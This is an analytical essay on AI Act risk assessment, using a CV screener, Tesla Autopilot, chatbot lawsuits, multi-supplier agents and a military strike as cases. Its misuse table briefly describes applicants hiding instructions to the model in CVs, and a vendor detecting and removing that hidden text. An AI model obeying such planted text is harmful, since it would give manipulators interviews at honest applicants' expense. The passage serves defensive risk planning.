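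Barrett and colleagues recommend that product, operations, user-experience, policy, ethics and security staff work on the list of foreseeable misuses, and that companies consider including researchers and outsiders. Contributors would do this work at every major stage from planning the system to retiring it, and revisit the list at important milestones or at least once a year. Barrett and colleagues also recommend a channel through which people inside and outside the company can report misuse, with protection for those who use it.

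A short version for the screener might look like this:

| Actor | Departure from intended use | Path to harm | Sign to monitor | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Accepts rejections without opening the CV | A wrong rejection stands, and a suitable applicant loses an interview | Many decisions within a few seconds | The page shows the CV before the recommendation |
| Employer | Screens applicants for warehouse jobs | The model marks people down for having no office experience | Job titles outside the tested list | The screener accepts only tested job types |
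| Personnel manager | Ranks current staff for redundancy | People lose their jobs because of a score that nobody tested for this purpose | Batches of CVs with no open vacancy | The screener works only with an open vacancy |
| Applicant | Hides instructions to the model in a CV | The applicant gets an interview at someone else's expense | Text that the software extracts but a reader can't see | The software removes hidden text |
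| Fraudster | Advertises invented vacancies | Applicants hand over personal details | A new account with many vacancies and no interviews | The vendor checks who its customers are |

The column of signs is the easiest to neglect. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into 488 questions for providers of recruitment tools. One question is which outputs or patterns the provider would treat as a sign of risk. Their examples include systematic rejection of candidates from certain linguistic backgrounds and an unexpected shift in how the tool ranks people.

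A check for misuse can flag honest people, and a badly chosen response to a flag can harm the people the assessment is supposed to protect. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 applicants hide instructions in their CVs. The vendor's check catches 95% of them, but it also flags 1% of honest applicants because their CV templates contain invisible text. It will therefore flag about 10 manipulators and 10 honest people. If the screener rejected everyone flagged, about half of those rejections would be unfair. Removing the hidden text and assessing the CV again deals with the manipulation without penalizing honest applicants for their templates.

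The vendor also needs some idea of how complete its list is. It could have two teams work separately and compare their results, using a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If the teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ cases, of which $m$ are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If two teams list 20 and 15 cases and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 25. The teams have found 23 different cases, so about two are missing. If only 5 appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 60, and half the cases would be missing. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all cases are equally easy to find. In practice both teams will find the obvious cases, so the true total is probably higher. A small overlap is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but a large one is weaker evidence that the vendor has finished.

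### Tesla Autopilot

A company can foresee misuse, write it down, and still fail to prevent it. Tesla's Autopilot controls a car's steering and speed, but the driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over. In May 2016, a Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, found that the driver should have been able to see the lorry for at least seven seconds before the crash.

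NHTSA ordered Tesla to describe the types of driver misuse it had considered. According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), Tesla had considered that drivers might misunderstand which mode the car was in, use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated. It had tested safeguards and built them into the car. If the car didn't detect the driver's hands on the wheel or another sign of engagement, it showed a warning. It sounded a chime after 15 seconds and a more pronounced one 10 seconds later, then began to slow down after another 5. At the 74 miles an hour that the Florida driver had set, a car travels about a kilometre in those 30 seconds.

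NHTSA concluded that these measures appeared to address any unreasonable risk from misuse. It closed the case in January 2017 without identifying a defect, though it reserved the right to act later. In one footnote, NHTSA cited a 1975 court decision under which reasonably foreseeable abuse by owners may count as a safety defect. In another, it acknowledged that drivers don't always read manuals and said manufacturers must therefore design with the inattentive driver in mind. Tesla told drivers in its manual not to use the steering function on city streets, but the car let them use it on any road.

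Seven years later, the regulator reached a very different conclusion. For NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators examined 956 reported crashes and set aside about half, for instance because the other vehicle was at fault or there was too little information. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
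| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |
| The driver switched off the automatic steering by accident and the car left the road | 111 |

Foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 109 frontal crashes in which investigators could determine when the hazard became visible. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those, at least ten seconds before. In 82% of 135 incidents, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or didn't brake at all.

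These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for being engaged. Hands on a steering wheel are easy to detect but a poor measure of whether someone is watching the road. NHTSA also found that, unlike other manufacturers, Tesla combined weak checks on the driver with a system that did a great deal by itself. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, which could discourage them from taking part in the driving. Other companies' systems let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA thought even the name "Autopilot" might lead people to trust the system too much.

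NHTSA's figures can't show how often misuse leads to a crash, or whether Autopilot prevented more crashes than it contributed to. Tesla mostly receives data about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes reported to American police involve an airbag. Even without a crash rate, the investigators could see that drivers were failing to react to hazards in plain view.

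Tesla's early list had included this misuse, so foreseeing more misuses wouldn't have helped. The list needed an attention check that drivers could not pass while looking away, and a number of crashes at which Tesla would have to reconsider its safeguards. In the screener's table, the sign to monitor should have a similar limit. For example, the vendor and the employer could agree to reopen that entry if recruiters spend under ten seconds on more than 5% of rejections.

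### The recall and the courts

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all of its roughly two million American cars with Autopilot. It disagreed with the finding that inadequate driver monitoring had led to the crashes, Electrek (2024) reported, but agreed to add warnings and alerts. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the remedy had five parts:

- an optional setting that makes it more obvious when a driver has accidentally switched off the steering;
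- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs away from highways;
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on;
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings;
- larger and higher warnings on the screen in some models.

By May 2024 NHTSA had counted 20 crashes in cars with the new software and opened an investigation into whether the remedy worked. Its testers covered the camera that watches the driver and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the recall. The optional setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy".

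Twenty crashes are little evidence that the recall failed unless we know how far those cars had travelled. NHTSA asked Tesla for the distance travelled with and without the remedy. It also asked how Tesla had tested the optional setting with human participants and whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes the setting would prevent. A provider should be able to answer the same questions about any safeguard against misuse. For instance, the screener's vendor should predict how many more CVs recruiters will open once the page shows the CV first, and then count how many more they open.

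In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Florida in April 2019 when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides León, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury awarded about $43 million in compensation and a further $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

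In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to about $129 million, three times the compensation. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had failed to apply Florida's legal cap. Limiting the punitive damages would not change Tesla's share of the responsibility.

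Tesla buyers are also suing the company over its promises of "self-driving" cars. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports that Tesla wants an appeals court to stop them from suing as a group. Tesla argues that there is no proof they all saw the statement in question. The case is about advertising, not misuse, but a company that advertises self-driving has a weaker argument that a driver who looked away was using the car in a way it never intended.

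In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described three more fatal American crashes in which Autopilot or Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), was reportedly engaged. That a system was on doesn't show that the driver misused it or that it caused the crash. Regulators published the records with parts blacked out, which makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether either happened.

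### Is the record worth the trouble?

The best reason to make the vendor write the list is that it sees many customers. Suppose one employer in 50 uses the screener on its own staff in a given year. A single employer would expect this once in 50 years, but a vendor with 200 customers would expect four cases a year.

The vendor may not know how easily hidden text can mislead the model, though, because another company trained it. Punzi and colleagues point out that model providers must give the authorities detailed technical documentation, but have to give only part of it to firms that build products on their models. The vendor can ask for more in its contract, and can itself test the finished screener with hidden text.

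The legal test covers only predictable behaviour with a particular product, so a vendor need not list every way people could misuse it. This excludes most far-fetched plots, such as a spy applying for a job in order to corrupt the screener. The rule that effort should grow with the possible harm limits the work further. A vendor can leave out a trivial and far-fetched misuse after a minute's thought, but should spend days on one that could expose every applicant's personal data.

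Employers also need the list to anticipate misuse. A warning that recruiters tend to stop opening CVs when they have too many files helps a manager who is about to set a target. Tesla's experience suggests that warnings are weak protection on their own. If the vendor can make the screener refuse warehouse jobs, it should do so rather than rely on a warning in the manual.

That kind of refusal can go too far. A vendor that writes down a possible misuse has to decide what to do about it, but doesn't have to forbid it. Forbidding everything on the list is the easiest response, but an employer hiring a hospital porter might then lose a tool that would have worked well. Barrett and colleagues suggest looking for beneficial uses at the same time, which is a good corrective. If several customers want to screen porters, the vendor could test the screener on that job and extend its intended purpose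 instead of banning the use.

A company's lawyers may worry that a claimant will use the list against it. The concern is reasonable, because a vendor that wrote "applicants will hide instructions in CVs" and then did nothing would look worse than one that had never thought of it. But leaving a misuse off the list offers little protection if the legal test is what a provider could have known with reasonable effort, and a provider of a high-risk system that keeps no record breaches Article 9 anyway.

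A dated list can also help the vendor. After an accident, almost any misuse looks foreseeable, and a record from before the accident is the best evidence of what a careful provider expected. In 2017, Tesla's evaluation of driver misuse helped it. By 2024, the crashes had shown that its safeguards were insufficient, and the evaluation no longer helped. The vendor should therefore record with each entry what it decided, why, and what would change its decision.

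The list might also teach people how to misuse the product. In the screener's table, this applies mainly to the applicant and the fraudster. Nobody needs to hide from recruiters the fact that tired people stop reading, and employers can't act on that risk unless they know about it. For the other two, the vendor can keep a full internal file and publish a shorter version:

| Subject | Full file, open to regulators | Shorter version for employers and the public |
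|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | The wording that misled the model, and how the check detects it | Applicants can hide instructions, and the software removes hidden text |
| Invented vacancies | The patterns that trigger a review of an account | How the vendor checks employers, and how to report a suspicious advert |
| Recruiters who stop reading | Results at each workload | The same results |

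The shorter version can easily leave out too much. Punzi and colleagues describe recruitment-tool providers who struggle to show compliance because they get so little information about the model inside their product. A sensible test is whether readers can still do what the vendor expects of them. An employer can watch for invented vacancies without knowing the exact pattern that triggers a review, but it can't set a safe workload without the results for recruiters.

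Finally, a written record of foreseen misuse makes it harder to blame every failure on user error. After Uber's fatal crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged only the operator, although investigators had also criticised the company. If the screener's file shows that the vendor and the employer both expected recruiters to stop reading at 300 files a day, neither can later blame a failure entirely on one recruiter's lapse. A vendor could still abuse the list by copying every entry into its terms of use as a prohibition and blaming whoever breaks one. An inspector can check for this by counting how many entries have a safeguard other than a prohibition or a warning.

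### Products without a single purpose

The legal definition works for a screener because the vendor specified what it is for. It works much less well for a general-purpose model or a chatbot that people use for homework, coding, medical questions and companionship, because hardly anything counts as misuse if almost any conversation is an intended use.

One solution is to start from the harm and work back to who might cause it. Barrett and colleagues designed their method so that a developer could assess an underlying AI system before knowing every product that would use it. They note that OpenAI listed several categories of potential misuse when it announced the language model GPT-2 in 2019, and later told developers which uses of GPT-3 it would not allow.

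NIST took a similar approach in its voluntary guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). It published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The drafts recommend that developers anticipate how people could misuse a model, measure the risk, protect the model from theft, and confirm that the risk is under control before release. They also recommend that developers collect reports of misuse after release and respond to them. The drafts concentrate on people who set out to cause serious harm, such as with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and are much less help with users who mean no harm but trust a chatbot too much.

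Several US states have sued OpenAI over harms of that second sort. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

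These are allegations, whereas the findings about Autopilot followed a regulator's review of hundreds of crashes. Misuse was also easier to identify in Tesla's case. Tesla told drivers to watch the road, so looking away was clearly misuse, and the argument was about how much Tesla should have done to prevent it. A lonely teenager who confides in a chatbot may be using it much as the company expects. If a provider presents its product as suitable for children, a child's conversation with it is hard to call misuse, and the provider should assess it as ordinary use. Florida's position also shows how unsettled companies' responsibility is. The state sued OpenAI in June, and in July it asked a court to overturn the judgment against Tesla.

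A chatbot's provider can list the kinds of people it should expect, even though it can't list every conversation. They include a child who claims to be an adult, someone in a mental health crisis, and a patient who asks the chatbot instead of calling a doctor. Each could have a row like those in the screener's table. The hardest column to fill in would be the sign to monitor, because the provider would have to look for distress in private conversations, and some people would stop talking openly if they knew they were being monitored.

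## Who should assess the risk, provider or deployer?

The provider's customers have much of the evidence about how people use or misuse a product. For example, the vendor can find out by testing that the screener wrongly recommends rejecting 40% of applicants with a career break, and the employer can find out from a trial that its recruiters accept 75% of those recommendations. An applicant with a career break therefore has a 30% chance of losing an interview to the fault, but neither company can work that out alone. The vendor knows only that the chance is between 0 and 40%, while the employer knows that most wrong rejections will stand but not how many there are. The company that trained the model may not know either figure, or even that anyone is using its model to hire people.

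A provider can't close this gap just by testing in a real workplace. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, which lost money. With a better model and a second AI agent as "CEO", the business did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system did badly at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it ordered live fish, gave away a PlayStation 5 and lost more than $1,000. This is only an anecdote, and journalists may be unusually likely to try to trick an AI system. Still, Anthropic knew the system as well as anyone, and the results in its own offices were a poor guide to how the system would perform at the newspaper.

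### What the vendor must tell the employer

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that let deployers interpret the output and use it appropriately. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, gives the minimum contents. They include:

- the intended purpose, the accuracy the provider measured, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it;
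- "when appropriate", how the system performs for particular groups and what input data it needs;
- the human oversight measures, and help with interpreting the output;
- changes the provider has already planned, necessary maintenance, and how to collect and read the logs.

The results for particular groups matter most to the employer. If a vendor reported only 96% accuracy, the employer would not know about the 40% figure. It would be hard to argue that group results are not "appropriate" for a hiring tool, but the vendor is the first to decide whether they are.

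The list doesn't explicitly include how many wrong recommendations recruiters caught in the vendor's trial, or how many files they handled each day. The employer could therefore receive complete instructions and still not know whether its workload resembles the one in the trial.

### What the employer must do

Under Article 26, the employer must follow the instructions and make sure the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the screener and report relevant information to the vendor. If it has reason to think following the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the screener and inform the vendor and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately, first to the vendor.

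The employer must tell applicants that it uses the screener. Before it uses a high-risk system on its own workers, it must also inform them and their representatives. These duties, like the vendor's, start in December 2027.

Article 26 doesn't clearly require an employer that ignores the vendor's maximum workload to stop using the system, because the duty to stop covers risks from use "in accordance with the instructions". That employer is already breaking the rule on following instructions. But the article preserves its freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the vendor's oversight measures, and the employer might cite this freedom to defend a workload of 300 files a day.

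The employer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, which may be too short to reveal a pattern. A firm with 300 applicants a year would have about 15 with a career break, so six months of logs would cover only seven or eight of them. If the vendor has 200 such customers, their combined logs would cover about 1,500 applicants with a career break. The vendor is therefore much better placed to find the fault, if its customers share what they know and data protection law allows it.

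Article 26 does not require a private employer to assess its use of the screener as a whole. Article 27 requires a similar assessment, but mainly from public bodies. Terren complains that deployers' duties are mostly procedural, and that nobody assesses whether a deployer has the capacity, incentives and safeguards to use the system responsibly. He points out that a multinational with lawyers and audit procedures falls into the same risk class as a small recruitment platform with an off-the-shelf tool.

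### From screening applicants to ranking staff

Now suppose the employer has to cut 50 of its 500 jobs, and a manager proposes using the screener to rank the staff. Article 25 lists three situations in which a deployer takes on a provider's duties:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

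The third doesn't apply, because the screener was already high-risk. Ranking people for dismissal is high-risk too, since the Act's list covers decisions to end employment as well as hiring. The answer therefore depends on whether the employer has made a "substantial modification", which includes an unplanned change to the system that alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

The employer has almost certainly done this if it rewrites the screener's instructions so that the tool scores staff for dismissal. If the manager only uploads 500 staff CVs to the unaltered screener, it is less clear that anyone has changed the system. The employer might still be a deployer, though one that is breaking the instructions for use. The danger to staff is much the same either way, so the employer should act as the provider in both cases.

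| Step | Who must assess | What they must assess |
|---|---|---|
| A company supplies the model | Model provider | Systemic risks, if the model is among the most capable |
| The vendor sells the screener for office-job applicants | Vendor | Risks in hiring, and foreseeable misuse such as ranking staff |
| The employer screens applicants | Employer, as deployer | Whether its data are suitable and whether risks appear in use |
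| A manager uploads staff CVs to the unaltered screener | Unclear | The new use, which may have no assessor beyond the vendor's entry on misuse |
| The employer rewrites the instructions to rank staff | Employer, as provider | All the risks of using the system for dismissals |
| The employer ranks its staff | Employer, as provider and deployer | The same risks, with evidence from actual use |

As the new provider, the employer would have to run the full risk management process, write the technical documentation, set up a quality management system and carry out a conformity assessment. The vendor would no longer be the provider of that version, but would have to help. The Council of the EU's text of the amending regulation (2026) now specifies that this help includes adequate technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

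A company is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The screener's vendor can hardly use that exemption, because its system is high-risk from the start. The maker of an ordinary chatbot could use it, and an employer that used the chatbot to rank staff might then have to assess it with little help. But a brief disclaimer may not be enough. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material.

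Little of the vendor's evidence would apply to dismissals. The vendor's test applications had right answers because a careful reader could compare each CV with the job requirements, but nobody can tell from a CV how well someone has done their job for the past six years. Mistakes would also be more serious, because a person would lose a job they already have.

Suppose 25 of the 500 staff have had a career break. If the employer cut one job in ten even-handedly, two or three of them would lose their jobs. If the screener wrongly ranked 40% of them at the bottom, as it does with applicants, ten would. A careful assessment would probably conclude that the employer should not use the screener to decide whose jobs to cut.

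### Giving most of the work to the provider

The efficiency argument for testing a model once also applies to the product. A thorough assessment might take the vendor 300 hours, while 200 employers each spending 40 hours on an assessment from scratch would spend 8,000 hours in total. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite experience from American cybersecurity policy, where software suppliers sometimes passed risk on to users who had little practical control over it.

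The vendor can even control part of the operating context. It could sell only to employers that accept a maximum workload per recruiter, and build the screener to stop when a recruiter exceeds that limit. This would protect applicants to a small firm that has nobody qualified to assess the risk.

A vendor has an obvious reason not to inspect its customers too closely. It also can't decide whether a recent career break matters for a particular job, or see what happens to a recruiter who misses a target. An employer with no duty to assess the risk might take the vendor's approval as permission to stop thinking about it.

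### Giving most of the work to the deployer

The employer decides whether to use a screener, which jobs to use it for and how much time recruiters get. It can also stop using the screener at any time, without waiting for the provider to release a new version. Those decisions create much of the risk, so there is a good case for making the employer assess it.

This is most convincing when the task is limited to a specific use. The employer would start from the harms its own hiring could cause and trace them back to their sources. It would not have to investigate whether the model could help someone build a weapon or attack a power station. Guidance from the White House budget office similarly tells federal agencies to assess particular uses of AI rather than AI in general.

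Terren's criticisms suggest that such an assessment should add to Article 26 by having the employer examine whether its targets reward careless approval, whether its staff have the skills and time to find mistakes, and whether an applicant can get a decision changed. A vendor can ask about these things, but only the employer can fix them.

The weakness of having the employer assess the risk is that it judges its own conduct and depends on others for the technical evidence. If it finds that the screener marks down applicants with career breaks, it may not know whether the cause is the model, the vendor's instructions or the software that reads CVs.

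### Sharing the work without losing responsibility

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that neither model providers nor deployers can fully assess the risk alone. Model providers usually have more technical expertise, while system providers and deployers understand the use better. Some safeguards, such as stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, work best in the model itself. But some risks appear only once someone connects the model to particular tools in a particular workplace, so the assessment has to continue there.

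When several parties share the risk assessment, each may do a little and none may be responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands" in a 1996 article on accountability for computer systems. The vendor of a hiring tool can say that recruiters make the decisions, the employer can say that it followed the vendor's instructions, and the model provider can say that it never offered a hiring tool.

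Shared assessment also fails if one party can't get the facts it needs. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model is entitled to only part of the documentation that the authorities can see. Punzi and colleagues add that trade secrets can restrict access further, and that such firms rarely have the bargaining power to demand more. The employer then has to explain decisions to applicants using instructions from a vendor that may not fully understand its own product.

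Article 25 addresses the gap through contracts. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The July 2026 amendment added suppliers of AI models to the article's list of suppliers. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, but it had not done so when Punzi and colleagues wrote their paper. Without such terms, a small vendor has a legal right to an agreement but little help in negotiating a good one.

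### Mapping the system first

Another proposal would have policymakers start with a harm and map the people, organisations and technology that together produce it before deciding who should do what. Deployers would assess their specific uses and leave systemic risks to others. Companies would also have to bring in outsiders with relevant knowledge, and governments would pay for shared testing facilities.

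For unfair hiring, such a map would include the model, the vendor's instructions, the recruiters' targets, the job advert and the route for complaints. It might show that the cheapest remedy is to hide employment dates, which the vendor can do, or to slow the recruiters down, which only the employer can do. The map resembles the control structure in Leveson's method, but a public body would draw it once for each kind of harm, so that each company doesn't have to start from scratch.

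The argument for bringing in outsiders draws on work by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who study regulation across borders. In 2009 they identified four qualities that setting and enforcing standards requires: independence, representativeness, expertise and the capacity to act. Companies tend to lack the first two. For the screener, the qualities might be distributed like this:

| | Independent? | Represents applicants? | Main expertise | Can change |
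|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | No | No | The product | The screener |
| Employer | No | No | The jobs and the recruiters | Targets, jobs and appeals |
| Carers' organisation | Yes | Those with caring breaks | What CVs leave out | Little directly |
| Regulator | Yes | Indirectly | The law | What companies must do |

None of the four could do the whole assessment well. A carers' organisation could write test CVs that the vendor doesn't see in advance, the vendor could run them, and the employer could test its recruiters on the results. The organisation would need funding, which shouldn't come directly from the vendor it is checking.

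Regulators have too few staff to do all the assessments themselves. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units with many other duties, and that Germany's draft law proposed 100 full-time posts for its national body. Regulators could inspect a sample of assessments and combine information from many companies, but they couldn't visit every employer that buys a screener.

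A public map can go out of date. It might still show a recruiter reading every rejection after employers have begun to replace that step with an agent. Each employer should therefore check the map against its own process and report any differences.

### Agents built from several firms' parts

Agents make the division of knowledge worse because they often combine products from more suppliers. The employer's recruitment agent might use a model from one company, software from the vendor, and calendar, email and identity-checking tools from three others. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that toolmakers can be central to what an agent does without being model or system providers under the Act. The Act relies mainly on contracts to involve them.

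Suppose an update makes the calendar tool send interview times without a time zone. The email tool then uses the employer's time zone, so applicants abroad get the wrong time and miss their interviews. The agent records them as absent and closes their applications. Each tool works as its maker intended, and a test of the model would find nothing wrong.

The vendor's agreements with its four suppliers cover four of the ten pairs among these five firms. The calendar and email companies, for example, may have no agreement with each other. Not every pair needs an agreement, but somebody has to test the parts together. The vendor should do this if it sells the complete agent. If the employer connected the tools itself, it may have modified the system enough to become the provider without realizing it.

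Contracts may not cover every part of a system. The duty to make a written agreement does not apply to most tools published under a free and open-source licence, though it does apply to general-purpose models published that way. The exemption is reasonable for a volunteer who publishes a calendar tool, but whoever adds that tool to a hiring agent has to test it without relying on its author.

Gardhouse and colleagues add that when agents from different companies deal with each other, no company can collect all the information it needs. They suggest that the AI Office or another central body could pool what companies already report under the Act. That body might then notice that applicants abroad were missing interviews at fifty employers.

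### The strike on a school in Minab

Knowledge was also divided in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven, a military system that uses AI, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The public accounts of what went wrong come from parties with different information and interests:

- **Press reports.** US officials cited in the press blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).
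- **Palantir.** The company says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).
- **Anthropic.** Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

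Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so none of these accounts should be treated as established. They don't necessarily contradict each other, because software can work as designed on outdated information, and a person can make the final decision without knowing how old that information is. The strike might also have happened without AI.

If Amodei, the head of the company that made the model, doesn't know whether it played a part, the company can't assess that use, however well it tests the model. A military has reasons to keep targeting secret from its suppliers, but if it does, it has to assess the whole process itself, with full test results from both companies. The AI Act wouldn't require this assessment, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

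To establish responsibility, investigators would need to know how old the intelligence was and whether the system displayed its date. They would also need to know who gave and received the warnings, what, if anything, Claude contributed, and how much time the person who approved the strike had to check it.

### What the parties would have to share

An employer's hiring process is less secret, so the parties can share more. For anyone to assess the screener in use, at least this information would have to pass between them:

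| From | To | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Vendor | Known failures, relevant test results, and notice before the model changes |
| Toolmakers | Vendor | Changes in what their tools send or accept |
| Vendor | Employer | Errors for each group, the workload in its trials, and uses it has not tested |
| Employer | Vendor | Actual workloads and types of job, how often recruiters overrule the screener, and any proposed new purpose |
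| Applicants and staff | Employer and regulator | Mistakes in their files, and harm the employer can't see |
| Regulator | All of them | Patterns across many employers |

Most of this doesn't require anyone to reveal how a model works. The employer needs to know that a new version wrongly rejects more people with career breaks, but it doesn't need the training data. If the vendor needs secret details, it could test the model under a confidentiality agreement, or an independent tester could test it and report only the results.

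The timing of a provider's notice about changes matters as much as its content. Suppose the model provider releases a new version on Monday and the vendor finds the career-break fault on Friday. If the employer handles 1,000 applications that week, about 50 come from people with career breaks, and recruiters will have wrongly rejected 15 of these applicants before they learn of the fault. With two weeks' notice and the option of staying on the old version, the vendor could test the new version before switching.

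Someone also has to combine the vendor's information with the employer's. It is probably best for the vendor to be responsible for the product and the employer for each use of it, with a named person at the employer who can refuse to start using it. That person would multiply the vendor's 40% by the recruiters' 75%, see that three in ten applicants with career breaks would lose their chance of an interview, and keep the screener off until one of those figures came down.
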